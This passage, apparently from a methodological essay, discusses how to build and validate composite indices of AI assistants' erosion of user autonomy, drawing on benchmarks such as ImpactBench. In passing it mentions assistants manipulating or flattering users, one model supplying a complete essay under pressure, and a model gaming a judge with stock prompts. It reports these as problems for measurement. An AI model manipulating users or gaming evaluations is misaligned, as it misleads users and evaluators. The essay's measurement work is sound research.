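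The second step is to select indicators. Chat logs are easier to collect than unaided tests, so a team that uses whatever data it has will end up with an index of conversations. Any team also has to choose a denominator for whatever it counts. Suppose one assistant manipulates its user in 2% of conversations and another in 5%, but people have 50 conversations a month with the first and 10 with the second. The second is worse per conversation, but the first is worse per user because its users average one manipulative conversation a month, compared with one every two months for users of the second.

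Missing data do the most damage when people leave out a value because of what it is, as when rich households decline to state their income. Tests taken without AI are likely to have this problem, because the people who rely most on AI have the most reason to skip them. If 80 of 100 users take the test and average 70%, and the 20 who skip it would have averaged 40%, the true average is 64%. Leaving out those 20 gives 70%, and so does assigning them the average of the other 80. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* points out that no statistical test can detect this pattern.

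Researchers often predict a missing value from a person's other scores. This works on a reflective scale, where the other items help predict the missing one. If the components are uncorrelated, as they can be in a formative index, the best linear prediction is the group average, so the index misses any loss of autonomy specific to that person on the missing component. It would be safer to publish the index under several assumptions about the missing values.

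Normalisation puts the components on a common scale. A common method, min-max, sets the lowest score in the sample on each component to 0 and the highest to 1. Suppose assistants P, Q and R score 70, 60 and 50 on support for learning, and 50, 65 and 40 on support for decisions. After min-max, P averages 0.70 and Q averages 0.75. If a new assistant with scores of 50 and 90 joins the sample, the range for decisions doubles, and P averages 0.60 and Q averages 0.50. Their order has reversed although neither assistant has changed. Companies release models so often that this would happen regularly. The team can avoid it by using a fixed reference, such as the test results of similar people who don't use AI, which also makes zero mean no loss.

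### Where the weights come from

Most composites use equal weights, but the result depends on what the team building the index counts as one component. If the team averages the four dimension scores of AIDep-22 with one unaided test, dependence gets 80% of the weight. If it first averages the four dimensions into one score, dependence gets 50%. Avila and colleagues call this implicit weighting. Equal weights are reasonable when nobody can justify anything else, but the team still has to justify how it grouped the components.

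Experts can set the weights instead. In budget allocation, each expert distributes a fixed number of points among the indicators. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* recommends this for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because longer lists overtax the experts. Researchers can also infer weights from people's choices. Avila and colleagues describe experiments in which people choose between hypothetical cancer treatments that differ in years of survival and in side effects. A regression then estimates how much survival people would give up for milder side effects. Researchers measuring autonomy could ask people to choose between an assistant that weakens their unaided writing and one that leaves them anxious whenever it is offline.

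Health researchers still disagree about whether patients or the general public should set the weights in a health index. The question is harder for autonomy, since someone who no longer cares about judging for themselves may give that loss little weight. A panel that sets the weights should therefore include people who don't use AI much.

Weights can also be based on how well each component predicts an outcome. In one screening study that Avila and colleagues describe, people answered a questionnaire and then had a physical examination and tests. Clinicians who hadn't seen the answers used the test results to judge how likely each person was to have the disease, and a regression weighted each question by how well it predicted their judgement. A team could calibrate a short questionnaire against a long unaided test in the same way. The questionnaire would be a good substitute for that test,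 but it would give little weight to distress if distress didn't predict test results, however much distress mattered to users.

Principal component analysis uses the correlations between components to find the weighted sum that varies most across people or models. Components that rise and fall together add more variance to the sum, so they receive large weights, and a component that varies on its own receives a small one. For example, if three components have equal variances, the first two correlate at 0.8, and the third correlates at 0.1 with each of them, the first principal component gives 89% of the weight to the first two and 11% to the third. If the third were uncorrelated with the others, its weight would be zero.

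Weighting components by how strongly they correlate with one another suits a reflective scale, where an item that varies independently of the rest is probably mostly error. It is the wrong method for a formative index. If two of three components are correlated, they partly repeat each other, yet this method gives the least weight to the third, which is the only one that adds something separate.

The six behaviours in HumanAgencyBench show how large the distortion can be. The table gives each behaviour's weight in the first principal component, calculated from the correlations across 25 models and scaled so that the largest weight is 1.

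| Behaviour | Weight |
|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | 1.00 |
| Correct Misinformation | 1.00 |
| Encourage Learning | 0.82 |
| Defer Important Decisions | 0.20 |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | 0.01 |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | −0.23 |

An index with these weights would give no weight to value manipulation and would penalise a model for declining to be a user's romantic partner. The weights reflect which behaviours happened to correlate in one set of models, and nobody would choose them to represent what autonomy requires.

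The procedure in the OECD handbook is less extreme, because it keeps several principal components and weights each by the variance it explains. The resulting weights can still depend on how the factors are extracted. In the handbook's running example, a United Nations index of technological achievement with data for 23 countries, university enrolment in science, mathematics and engineering received a weight of 0.16 with one extraction method and 0.02 with another. According to the handbook, such weights only correct for overlap between indicators and don't measure the indicators' importance.

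Correcting for overlap also takes judgement. In an index of firms' readiness for online business, the share of firms using the internet correlated at 0.88 with the share that had a website. Someone building the index might treat these as one thing measured twice, or as two steps that both matter. A team measuring the erosion of autonomy would face the same question if distress and lost skill correlated strongly. They would still be two harms, and someone who suffered both would be worse off than someone who suffered only one.

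### A weight is not an influence

Suppose an index is the equally weighted average of two uncorrelated components with standard deviations of 20 and 5. The variance of the index is (20² + 5²)/4, or 425/4, and the first component supplies 400 of the 425. It therefore accounts for 94% of the variance and almost entirely determines the ranking.

Correlations between components can also make a component's influence on the index differ from its weight. If three components have equal variances and equal weights, and the first two correlate at 0.8 while the third is uncorrelated with both, the index shares 70% of its variance with each of the first two and 22% with the third.

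To give the components with standard deviations of 20 and 5 equal influence, a builder can weight them 0.2 and 0.8. But if assistants hardly differ in how often they manipulate people, the small spread may be mostly measurement error, which the larger weight magnifies. The new weights also mean that one point on the second component makes up for four on the first. According to the OECD, weights in an average express such trade-offs, although builders usually think of them as importance.

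### What a good score may make up for

How far a high score on one component can offset a low score on another depends on the rule for combining components as well as on the weights. Suppose Assistant A scores 90 for supporting learning, 90 for supporting freedom from manipulation and 20 for supporting control over decisions, while Assistant B scores 65 on all three parts of autonomy.

| Rule | A | B | What the rule claims about autonomy |
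|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 66.7 | 65 | A gain in one part makes up for an equal loss in another, however low that part has fallen. |
| Geometric mean | 54.5 | 65 | Parts can make up for one another, but a point matters more where the score is low. |
| Minimum | 20 | 65 | Autonomy is only as good as its weakest part. |

The arithmetic mean gives A's developer no particular reason to work on decisions, because a point there counts the same as a point on any other component. Under the geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, an extra point on decisions is worth 4.5 times as much to A as an extra point on learning. A would overtake B by raising its decisions score from 20 to 34, whereas raising both of its other scores to 100 would bring it to only 58.5, still behind B. Under the minimum, A would need to score more than 65 on decisions to overtake B.

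Some rules that forbid compensation still favour A. One method in the OECD handbook uses only the order of the scores on each component, so a large lead on one component can't make up for losing on the others. With equal weights, A wins by two components to one, and would still win if its score of 20 fell to zero. Another method, called "benefit of the doubt", gives each competitor the weights that produce its highest score. A's weight would all go to learning and B's to decisions, so both would get a perfect score. Companies might like that method, but a buyer couldn't use it to choose between these two assistants.

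The choice between the rules should depend on whether one part of autonomy can replace another. Help with algebra and help with geometry are partly interchangeable as support for learning, so an arithmetic mean is reasonable within that component. Good teaching doesn't make up for the assistant taking over a decision, which is a reason to use the geometric mean or the minimum across components. But the minimum depends on a single score, so one badly written test can determine the whole ranking.

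Sensitivity analysis shows how much such choices matter. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* advises builders to vary the indicators, the treatment of missing data, the scaling, the weights and the aggregation rule, and to publish the resulting range of ranks. With equal weights and the arithmetic mean, A leads by 66.7 to 65. A buyer who saw only those scores would not know that A leads only while decisions have less than 36% of the weight, or less than 22% with the geometric mean. If each weight is a random number between 0 and 1, rescaled so that the three add up to 1, A leads in about 55% of draws with the arithmetic mean and 28% with the geometric mean.

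### ImpactBench

ImpactBench involves all of these choices on a large scale. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues collected 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, each describing one behaviour, such as inviting users to reason for themselves or writing a student's essay. They tested ten models on each metric in six simulated conversations, three with a teenager and three with an adult, for a total of 48,540 conversations. A judge model assessed whether the behaviour occurred. A model passes a positive metric (460 of the 809) if it shows a good behaviour, and a negative metric (the other 349) if it avoids a harmful one.

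| | Good behaviour shown | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |

Learning had the lowest pass rate of all 14 subareas for good behaviour, and agency had the third lowest. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 first asked a student for ideas but later, under pressure, supplied a complete essay. As with DarkBench, the tests were designed to provoke failures, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. Experts also disagree about what good teaching looks like. When five experts rated the same nine conversations for a step-by-step approach to learning, pairs agreed only 44% of the time.

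The main results count every conversation equally, so a benchmark's weight depends on how many metrics it contributed. A Stanford taxonomy of chatbot harms supplies 109 of the 349 negative metrics (31%), while a benchmark on giving information without steering the user's choice supplies eight (2%). Archiwaranguprok and colleagues therefore recalculated the rates with each benchmark weighted equally. The ten models' ranking on good behaviour stayed the same, but their ranking on harm avoided changed.

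| Model | Harm avoided, conversations weighted equally | Harm avoided, benchmarks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% (5th) | 55.9% (5th) |

Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B also swapped sixth and seventh place. With equal benchmark weights, less than one percentage point separates second place from fourth, so Luna's fall is less significant than it looks.

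The researchers also removed each benchmark in turn. Terra kept its lead over Luna on harm avoided whichever benchmark they removed. Its lead on good behaviour was only 0.2 points and reversed when they left out either the Stanford taxonomy or KORA, a benchmark of child safety. Resampling the metrics 10,000 times gave consistent results. The 95% interval for Terra's lead ran from −1.3 to 1.7 points on good behaviour and from 0.4 to 3.8 on harm avoided. These intervals don't include variation from rerunning the conversations or the judge.

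A narrower definition changes the top of the ranking more than reweighting does. Five of the benchmarks deal closely with autonomy: an adaptation of HumanAgencyBench and four on offloading, cognitive autonomy, neutral information and intrusion into users' planning. Averaging their published rates for good behaviour with equal weights puts Claude Sonnet 5 first at 60%, ahead of Terra at 54%. The two are almost level on harm avoided, at 27% and 28%. The five benchmarks contain only 64 positive metrics, so the gap in good behaviour is uncertain, but a buyer interested in autonomy could reasonably prefer Claude Sonnet 5 even though it comes third on good behaviour overall.

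The same data show a weakness of the geometric mean. Every model failed every negative metric in the planning benchmark, so a geometric mean across benchmarks would give all ten models zero for avoiding harm, as would the minimum. The researchers say this benchmark's scoring rules need checking before anyone treats the zeros as a shared failing of the models.

### Good behaviour and avoided harm

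MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* explains that the project reports the two pass rates separately because a model can be helpful and still fail to avoid harm. Reporting them separately is also a decision about the construct, because it treats supporting people and not harming them as two things. Another team might see a single scale, with erosion at one end and support at the other. On that scale, writing a student's essay and failing to teach the student would count as the same lapse.

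The ranking of models gives little reason to separate the two rates, which correlate at 0.98 across the ten models. But a correlation across models doesn't determine what either rate means. Suppose an assistant refuses every request, and the judge finds that it avoids every harm and shows no good behaviour. Separate scores of 100% for avoiding harm and 0% for good behaviour would describe it well. Pooling all 809 metrics would give it 43%, close to the 47% of DeepSeek V4 Flash, the lowest-scoring real model.

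An index of autonomy erosion may not need the positive metrics. An assistant that answers a question about train times without encouraging the user to reflect may have withheld a benefit, but it hasn't reduced the user's autonomy. Positive metrics belong in such an index only where the lack of the good behaviour causes a loss of autonomy, as it might if a tutor never let students try a problem themselves. A team that wants to measure support for autonomy should include these metrics and say so in the index's name.

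Averaging the two rates would give harm avoided more influence than good behaviour, because it varies more across the ten models. Its standard deviation is 13.5 points, compared with 5.4 for good behaviour. If the variance the two rates share is split equally, harm avoided accounts for about 72% of the variance in the average.

### A profile or a total

The OECD handbook describes a long dispute between "aggregators", who think a single figure is meaningful and attracts policymakers' attention, and "non-aggregators", who would stop at a good set of indicators because they consider any weights arbitrary. The non-aggregators have a strong case when measuring autonomy. A total can hide a serious failing, as it did with assistant A's score of 20, and it discards the pattern of component scores a developer would need to fix anything. Three items rated from 1 to 5 can be answered in 125 ways but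 produce only 13 totals. Avila and colleagues note that this loss of information matters most when the components are uncorrelated, because more of the possible patterns then occur.

Different readers also need different parts of the profile. A teacher choosing a tutor cares about learning, and a charity running a helpline cares more about emotional dependence. The MIT Media Lab team therefore says it "imposes no single weighting" and doesn't name a best model. HumanAgencyBench's developers likewise discourage using it as a leaderboard.

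Supporters of aggregation can reply that people will calculate a total even if the researchers don't publish one. The handbook quotes a source that calls the temptation to do so "irresistible". A journalist or purchasing department given 14 subarea scores will probably average them, and so weight them equally without thinking about it.

ImpactBench supports this reply. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues argue against judging a model by a single score, yet the "AI Nutrition Label" on their public site has a line for "Overall Impact". It gives GPT-5.6 Luna a B− (0.71) and Claude Sonnet 5 a C+ (0.69). Both figures match the share of metrics the model passed when positive and negative metrics are pooled. If the grade is calculated this way, positive metrics have 57% of the weight because contributors happened to supply more of them.

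A team can answer both sides by publishing the profile together with the comparisons that hold under any weights. A model that scores higher than another on every component ranks higher under any set of positive weights. On ImpactBench's two overall pass rates, this settles the order of 41 of the 45 pairs of models and puts Terra ahead of all the others. For the remaining four pairs, the team can report which weights would change the order. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 has a higher weighted average than Grok 4.6 unless avoiding harm gets more than about 78% of the weight.

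## Validating the score and limiting its uses

A parent who sees ImpactBench's B− for GPT-5.6 Luna may conclude that the assistant is good for a child's schoolwork. The grade supports that conclusion only if assistants with better grades leave children more able to think for themselves, and no choice of weights can establish that. Testing specialists call this a question of validity, but they disagree about what validity is, and some of their definitions accommodate a formative index better than others.

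### Three theories of validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with qualities such as anxiety, for which psychologists have no fully adequate outside standard. To validate a test of such a quality, a researcher must set out a "nomological network" of predicted relations between the construct, other constructs and observable facts, and test the predictions. For AI dependence, the network might predict that high scorers become distressed when the service is down.

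Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is instead of declaring it valid. Suppose a dependence score correlates at 0.4 with yes-saying and at 0.6 with distress observed during a week without AI. By their reasoning, at least 16% (0.4²) of the score's reliable variance reflects something other than dependence and, tentatively, at least 36% (0.6²) reflects dependence, so the share that reflects dependence lies between 36% and 84%. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists quantify validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Evidence also can't settle a dispute over definitions. People who disagree about whether emotional reliance is a loss of autonomy will disagree about whether a correlation with it counts for or against the score.

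Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, restates a 1989 theory that validity belongs to the meaning of scores and the actions people base on them, not to the test itself. Evidence of validity therefore includes the social consequences of using the scores. The testing profession's *Standards*, quoted in *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021), also define validity in relation to "proposed uses of tests". A test can fail because it is too narrow, like a dependence questionnaire that ignores lost skill, or because it picks up something irrelevant. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), for example, excluded four benchmarks because formatting affected how models ranked.

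Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They want researchers to study how the attribute produces the scores rather than what else the scores correlate with. A reflective dependence scale could be valid in this sense, but a composite or a score built only from causal indicators could not.

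Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, explains that Borsboom treats validity as a property of instruments, while Messick treats it as a property of inferences. An index builder can use both ideas. An unaided writing test should be valid in Borsboom's sense, meaning that differences in skill cause the differences in results. The index's total score needs the kind of argument Messick describes, made separately for each use.

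### The evidence behind AI benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

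The reviewers classed 61.2% of the benchmarks as measuring a composite phenomenon, such as "agentic capabilities", which include recognising what a user intends and producing structured output. Some of these benchmarks may still be reflective measures, because a general ability might cause all the parts. Either way, Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts separately, though they accept that a combined score can help when no single measure is adequate.

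Benchmarks that share a label may not measure the same thing. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared benchmarks using a preliminary multi-trait multi-method analysis, which checks whether different methods agree about the same trait and distinguish it from others. The benchmarks agreed better on concrete harms such as fraud and adult content. The results for privacy, political campaigning, and hate, harassment and violence didn't support a straightforward comparison. Autonomy is at least as open to interpretation as privacy, so a buyer shouldn't treat two autonomy benchmarks as interchangeable.

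The autonomy benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 appeared too late to be included in Bean and colleagues' review. HumanAgencyBench and ImpactBench would have done better than most of the benchmarks in it, since both define their behaviours, check their automated judges against human judgements and report uncertainty. The experts' majority verdict matched that of ImpactBench's judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. This is evidence that the judge usually recognises a behaviour, but not that the behaviour changes anyone. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that evaluators must ultimately relate such behaviour to "validated human outcomes".

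### A checklist for reflective and formative scores

*A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (Muñoz, 2025) covers checks on content, the choice of indicators, collinearity (strong correlation between indicators) and relations to outside variables. The table adds reliability and the effect of leaving out a component, and compares formative and reflective scores.

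| Check | Reflective score | Formative score |
|---|---|---|
| Content coverage | The items are a sample of possible signs, so a gap mainly costs precision. | The components must cover the whole definition, because a gap changes what the score means. |
| Reliability | The items should agree with one another, and a retest should give similar results. | Each component should give similar results on a retest or with a second rater. |
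| Collinearity | Items should correlate as their loadings imply. Tetrad and invariance tests help to check this. | Components may correlate in any way, but strong correlations make estimated weights unstable. |
| Outside criteria | Items should relate to any outside variable in proportion to their loadings. | Components may each relate to it differently. In a causal-indicator model, their effects must keep the same proportions across outcomes. |
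| Omitting a component | Scores become less precise but keep their meaning. | The meaning changes, and rankings may too. The builder should report by how much. |

Whether a score is formative or reflective, its builders need a written definition, evidence that each indicator measures what its name suggests, and a check for irrelevant influences, such as a respondent's tendency to agree or a judge's preference for long replies. They also need uncertainty estimates, data from the people or models they want to describe, and evidence of what happens when others act on the score.

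Collinearity matters most when a regression sets the weights. If two components correlate at 0.9, the standard error of each weight is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated (1/√(1 − 0.9²)). Fixing the weights in advance avoids this problem.

Muñoz also suggests keeping the indicators that correlate with an outside variable representing the whole construct. This is risky for a measure of autonomy. If the outside variable were agreement with the statement "I could not manage without AI", scores on a writing test taken without AI might not correlate with it, because people misjudge their own skill. The researcher would then drop the only direct evidence of lost ability.

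A high alpha is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid formative score. Five questions about distress that correlate with one another at 0.6 have an alpha of 0.88, even though they don't measure lost skill. Adding a test of unaided skill that correlates with none of them lowers alpha to 0.80 but makes the index cover more of the definition. Cronbach and Meehl warned that "high internal consistency may lower validity".

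### Linking ratings of assistants to outcomes in people

Most autonomy benchmarks include no data on users. Yue and colleagues used only simulated users for CogManip to avoid manipulating real people. That is a good reason, but the effects on real users remain unknown.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a study of tutoring, comes closest to connecting the two. It randomly assigned 2,383 students to an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, an hour with a human tutor, or unrelated videos. The students answered questions modelled on the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, before and after the session. Those with AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, and by about as much as those with human tutors. Experts also compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems, and the researchers scored transcripts for six teaching behaviours.

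The ratings did predict one student reaction, since experts preferred the practice problems of AI tutors whose answers students disputed less often (a rank correlation of 0.71 in quantitative sessions). Their relation to learning is less clear. Anthropic's models did well on all three sets of ratings, but among the strongest quarter of students in the quantitative section, four of the five highest average gains came with Google's Gemini tutors, a result Northcutt and colleagues call exploratory. Faster replies also went with more messages, more correct practice and larger gains in quantitative sessions, but experts can't judge speed from a lesson plan.

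Even a study this large has limited power to validate ratings. Each AI tutor taught roughly 150 sessions, and individual gains had a standard deviation of about 16 points. Without further adjustment, a difference between two tutors' average gains would be statistically significant only if it were nearly 4 points, and the tutors' whole advantage over videos was about 6. Across 12 tutors, a correlation between ratings and gains would need to exceed about 0.58 to be significant. The final test also came in the same session, so it couldn't measure what students retained weeks later.

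A correlation between ratings and outcomes wouldn't be enough on its own. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes criterion validity, whether score differences relate to outside outcomes, from incremental validity, whether they add information beyond measures of general capability. HumanAgencyBench especially needs evidence of incremental validity, because larger models did better on several of its behaviours. Those models might leave users better informed simply because they know more.

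### A trial that could separate the models

Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning people to versions of one assistant that each target a single component of the score, then testing them weeks later. If the score combines how much work users delegate, how much praise they seek and how many decisions they hand over, one version would give hints instead of finished work, another would stop flattering users, and a third would set out options without choosing between them. A fourth group would use the ordinary assistant as a comparison, and a fifth would use it while taking part in a programme meant to reduce dependence in general, for example with planned days without AI.

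After eight weeks, everyone would take a test without AI, answer factual questions on subjects they had discussed with the assistant, and make choices that researchers could compare with priorities recorded at the start. The table gives invented effects for three of the groups, in standard deviations relative to the comparison group. Each cell lists the effects on unaided performance, accurate beliefs, and choices that match the person's priorities, in that order.

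| Score supported | Less delegation | Less flattery | General programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Causal-indicator | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.24, 0.16, 0.08 |
| Composite | 0.30, 0, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.05 | Any pattern |

In the reflective row, delegation and praise-seeking are only symptoms, so directly reducing either one changes none of the outcomes. These zeros would be convincing only if delegation and praise-seeking had fallen, so researchers must record the components throughout. The general programme should reduce all three components together, in proportion to their loadings. In the causal-indicator row, the outcomes improve in the same ratio (3:2:1) whichever component changed, as the proportionality constraint requires. If each component has its own pattern of effects, only a composite with a stated purpose is defensible.

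The trial would need about 670 people in each of five groups, or more than 3,300 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations at the p = 0.005 threshold in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. The standard error of each effect would be about 0.055, small enough to distinguish an effect of 0.20 from zero but not an effect of 0.05. The researchers might therefore be unable to confirm the smaller entries in the table.

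The guidelines also recommend fixing the model version and checking whether participants use other AI systems. If classmates are likely to share assistants, researchers should randomise whole classes. Each version would be designed to improve on the ordinary assistant, so nobody would have to receive a deliberately harmful one.

### The score as an outcome in an experiment

Suppose an index averages an offloading score of 60 and a flattery score of 50, giving 55. A redesign that cuts either score by 20 points lowers the index to 45. If it cuts offloading, people may work more slowly but keep more of their skills. If it cuts flattery, people delegate as much as before but hear more disagreement, which may correct some of their false beliefs. A redesign that cut offloading by 20 points and raised flattery by 20 would leave the index at 55, as if nothing had changed.

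*Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* uses diagrams with arrows from causes to effects to show when researchers can analyse a questionnaire's total score as a single outcome. They can do so if, for example, a therapy changes the answers to a depression questionnaire only by changing depression. This condition fails if the therapy reduces overeating without affecting depression, because the item on appetite then lowers the total. Similarly, a prompt to reread AI drafts could lower a dependence score by changing the answer to one item without reducing dependence.

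An assistant's effect on a formative total is a mixture of its effects on the components, so researchers without a randomised trial must deal with confounding for each component. In a comparison of two assistants' customers, for example, busy people may prefer the first assistant and also delegate more, while lonely people may prefer it and also seek more flattery. An analyst who adjusts for workload but not for loneliness will get the effect on flattery-seeking wrong. If that error is 8 points and flattery-seeking has half the weight in the index, the estimated effect on the index will be off by 4 points. When components affect one another over time, the analyst must also make sure that people started using the assistant before any of the components changed.

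Randomisation removes the confounding but doesn't show which component changed, so a trial report should give the effect on each component as well as on the total. The total is a reasonable main outcome if its weights reflect how much the harms matter to the people using the result, which is close to VanderWeele's condition for averaging harms.

### The score as a threshold for release

Suppose a regulator blocks any assistant that scores above 50 on an index where higher scores mean more erosion. With a standard error of 2 points, an assistant whose true score is 51 would pass about 31% of the time. If its developer could take the test five times, with independent errors, and submit the best result, it would pass about 84% of the time. The regulator could instead require a score low enough to be 95% confident that the true value is under 50, which here means 46.7 or less. The assistant at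 51 would then pass less than 2% of the time, but one with a true score of 47 would fail more than half the time, so the regulator would have to make a value judgment about which mistake is worse.

Weights can determine which assistants pass even without measurement error. Suppose assistant X scores 30 on offloading and 66 on manipulation, and assistant Y scores 66 and 30. With equal weights, both score 48 and pass. If the weight on offloading rises from 0.5 to 0.6, X scores 44.4 and Y scores 51.6, so only X passes. If the weight on manipulation rises to 0.6 instead, only Y passes.

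*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that models' rankings on manipulation did not carry over from one task to another, and that models manipulated at the highest rates only when given explicitly permissive instructions. If companies chose their own tests, they could choose ones on which their models do well, so the regulator should specify the tasks, the instructions and the number of attempts. It should also set a separate limit for any component of the score on which a bad result is unacceptable.

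A single cut-off is easier to defend on a well-validated reflective scale, because the weights matter less and every item is evidence of the same condition, but its consequences still need checking. Messick distinguishes between harm caused by a flawed test and harm that follows from an accurate one. If a good assistant fails because the judge marks down short replies, the measure is flawed. But a small company could also lose its only product because the measure correctly found that it manipulates people, and whether to help that company is a policy question.

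### The score as a training target

A developer who trains a model to improve a score will tend to start with the component that is easiest to improve. Suppose an index averages three components, and the same effort can lower an easy one by 30 points or a hard one by 10. Working on the easy one lowers the index by 10 points, compared with 3.3 for the hard one.

Whether the easy option is better depends on the model behind the score. If the score is a composite whose equal weights express what matters, the easy option is the larger improvement. In a causal-indicator model with coefficients of 0.1 for the easy component and 0.5 for the hard one, the easy option lowers the latent variable by 3 points and the hard option lowers it by 5. If the score is read as reflective, the developer would treat the lower total as evidence that the condition had improved, although training on one symptom may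 have left the condition unchanged.

Cronbach and Meehl discuss the same problem in coaching. A rise in pupils' test scores after coaching supports the test as a measure of intellectual functioning if their performance at school also improves, but counts against the test if only their test-taking improves. Similarly, an assistant that learned to end every reply with "What do you think?" might satisfy a judge looking for invitations to reason while its users kept copying its answers.

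Ordinary development can weaken a benchmark without intent to cheat, because researchers keep the techniques that do well on it. Bean and colleagues recommend withholding some test items for this reason. For an autonomy score, the evaluator should also withhold a whole component and test users without AI. If training improves only the components the developer could see, the developer can claim progress on those components but not on autonomy in general.

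### A reporting template

Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose that organisations write down what they want to know before choosing a metric. In their example, a rail company that plans to screen job applicants with AI wants to know, among other things, whether employees are "over-relying on the tool and losing critical skills". The paper treats both problems as a single construct, over-reliance, but staff could follow bad recommendations without losing any skill. A template with a field for each indicator's role would separate the two. Holmes and colleagues also want organisations to record which questions they can answer from the model's outputs and which require watching people use it.

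The template below uses invented results from a randomised trial of a writing assistant in secondary schools.

| Entry | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Whose autonomy, which loss and over what period | Pupils' loss of ability to plan, write and judge an essay without AI over one school year |
| Roles | Whether each indicator is an effect, cause, component or risk factor | Three unaided tests are components. Delegated writing is a possible cause, and hours of use are a risk factor. Both stay outside the total. |
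| Weights | The weights, the rule for combining scores, and who chose them | A panel of teachers and pupils chose equal weights and an arithmetic mean before the trial. |
| Uncertainty | Sampling error, and how far the total depends on the builder's choices | Loss of 12 points relative to pupils without the assistant (95% interval 8 to 16), or 9 to 15 if one component is left out |
| Component scores | Every component, on the same scale as the total | Planning 18, writing 12, judging 6 |
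| Permitted claims | What the evidence supports, and the likely misreadings it doesn't support | The assistant reduced these three skills on average in the schools tested. The score doesn't measure general dependence or predict losses in other subjects. |
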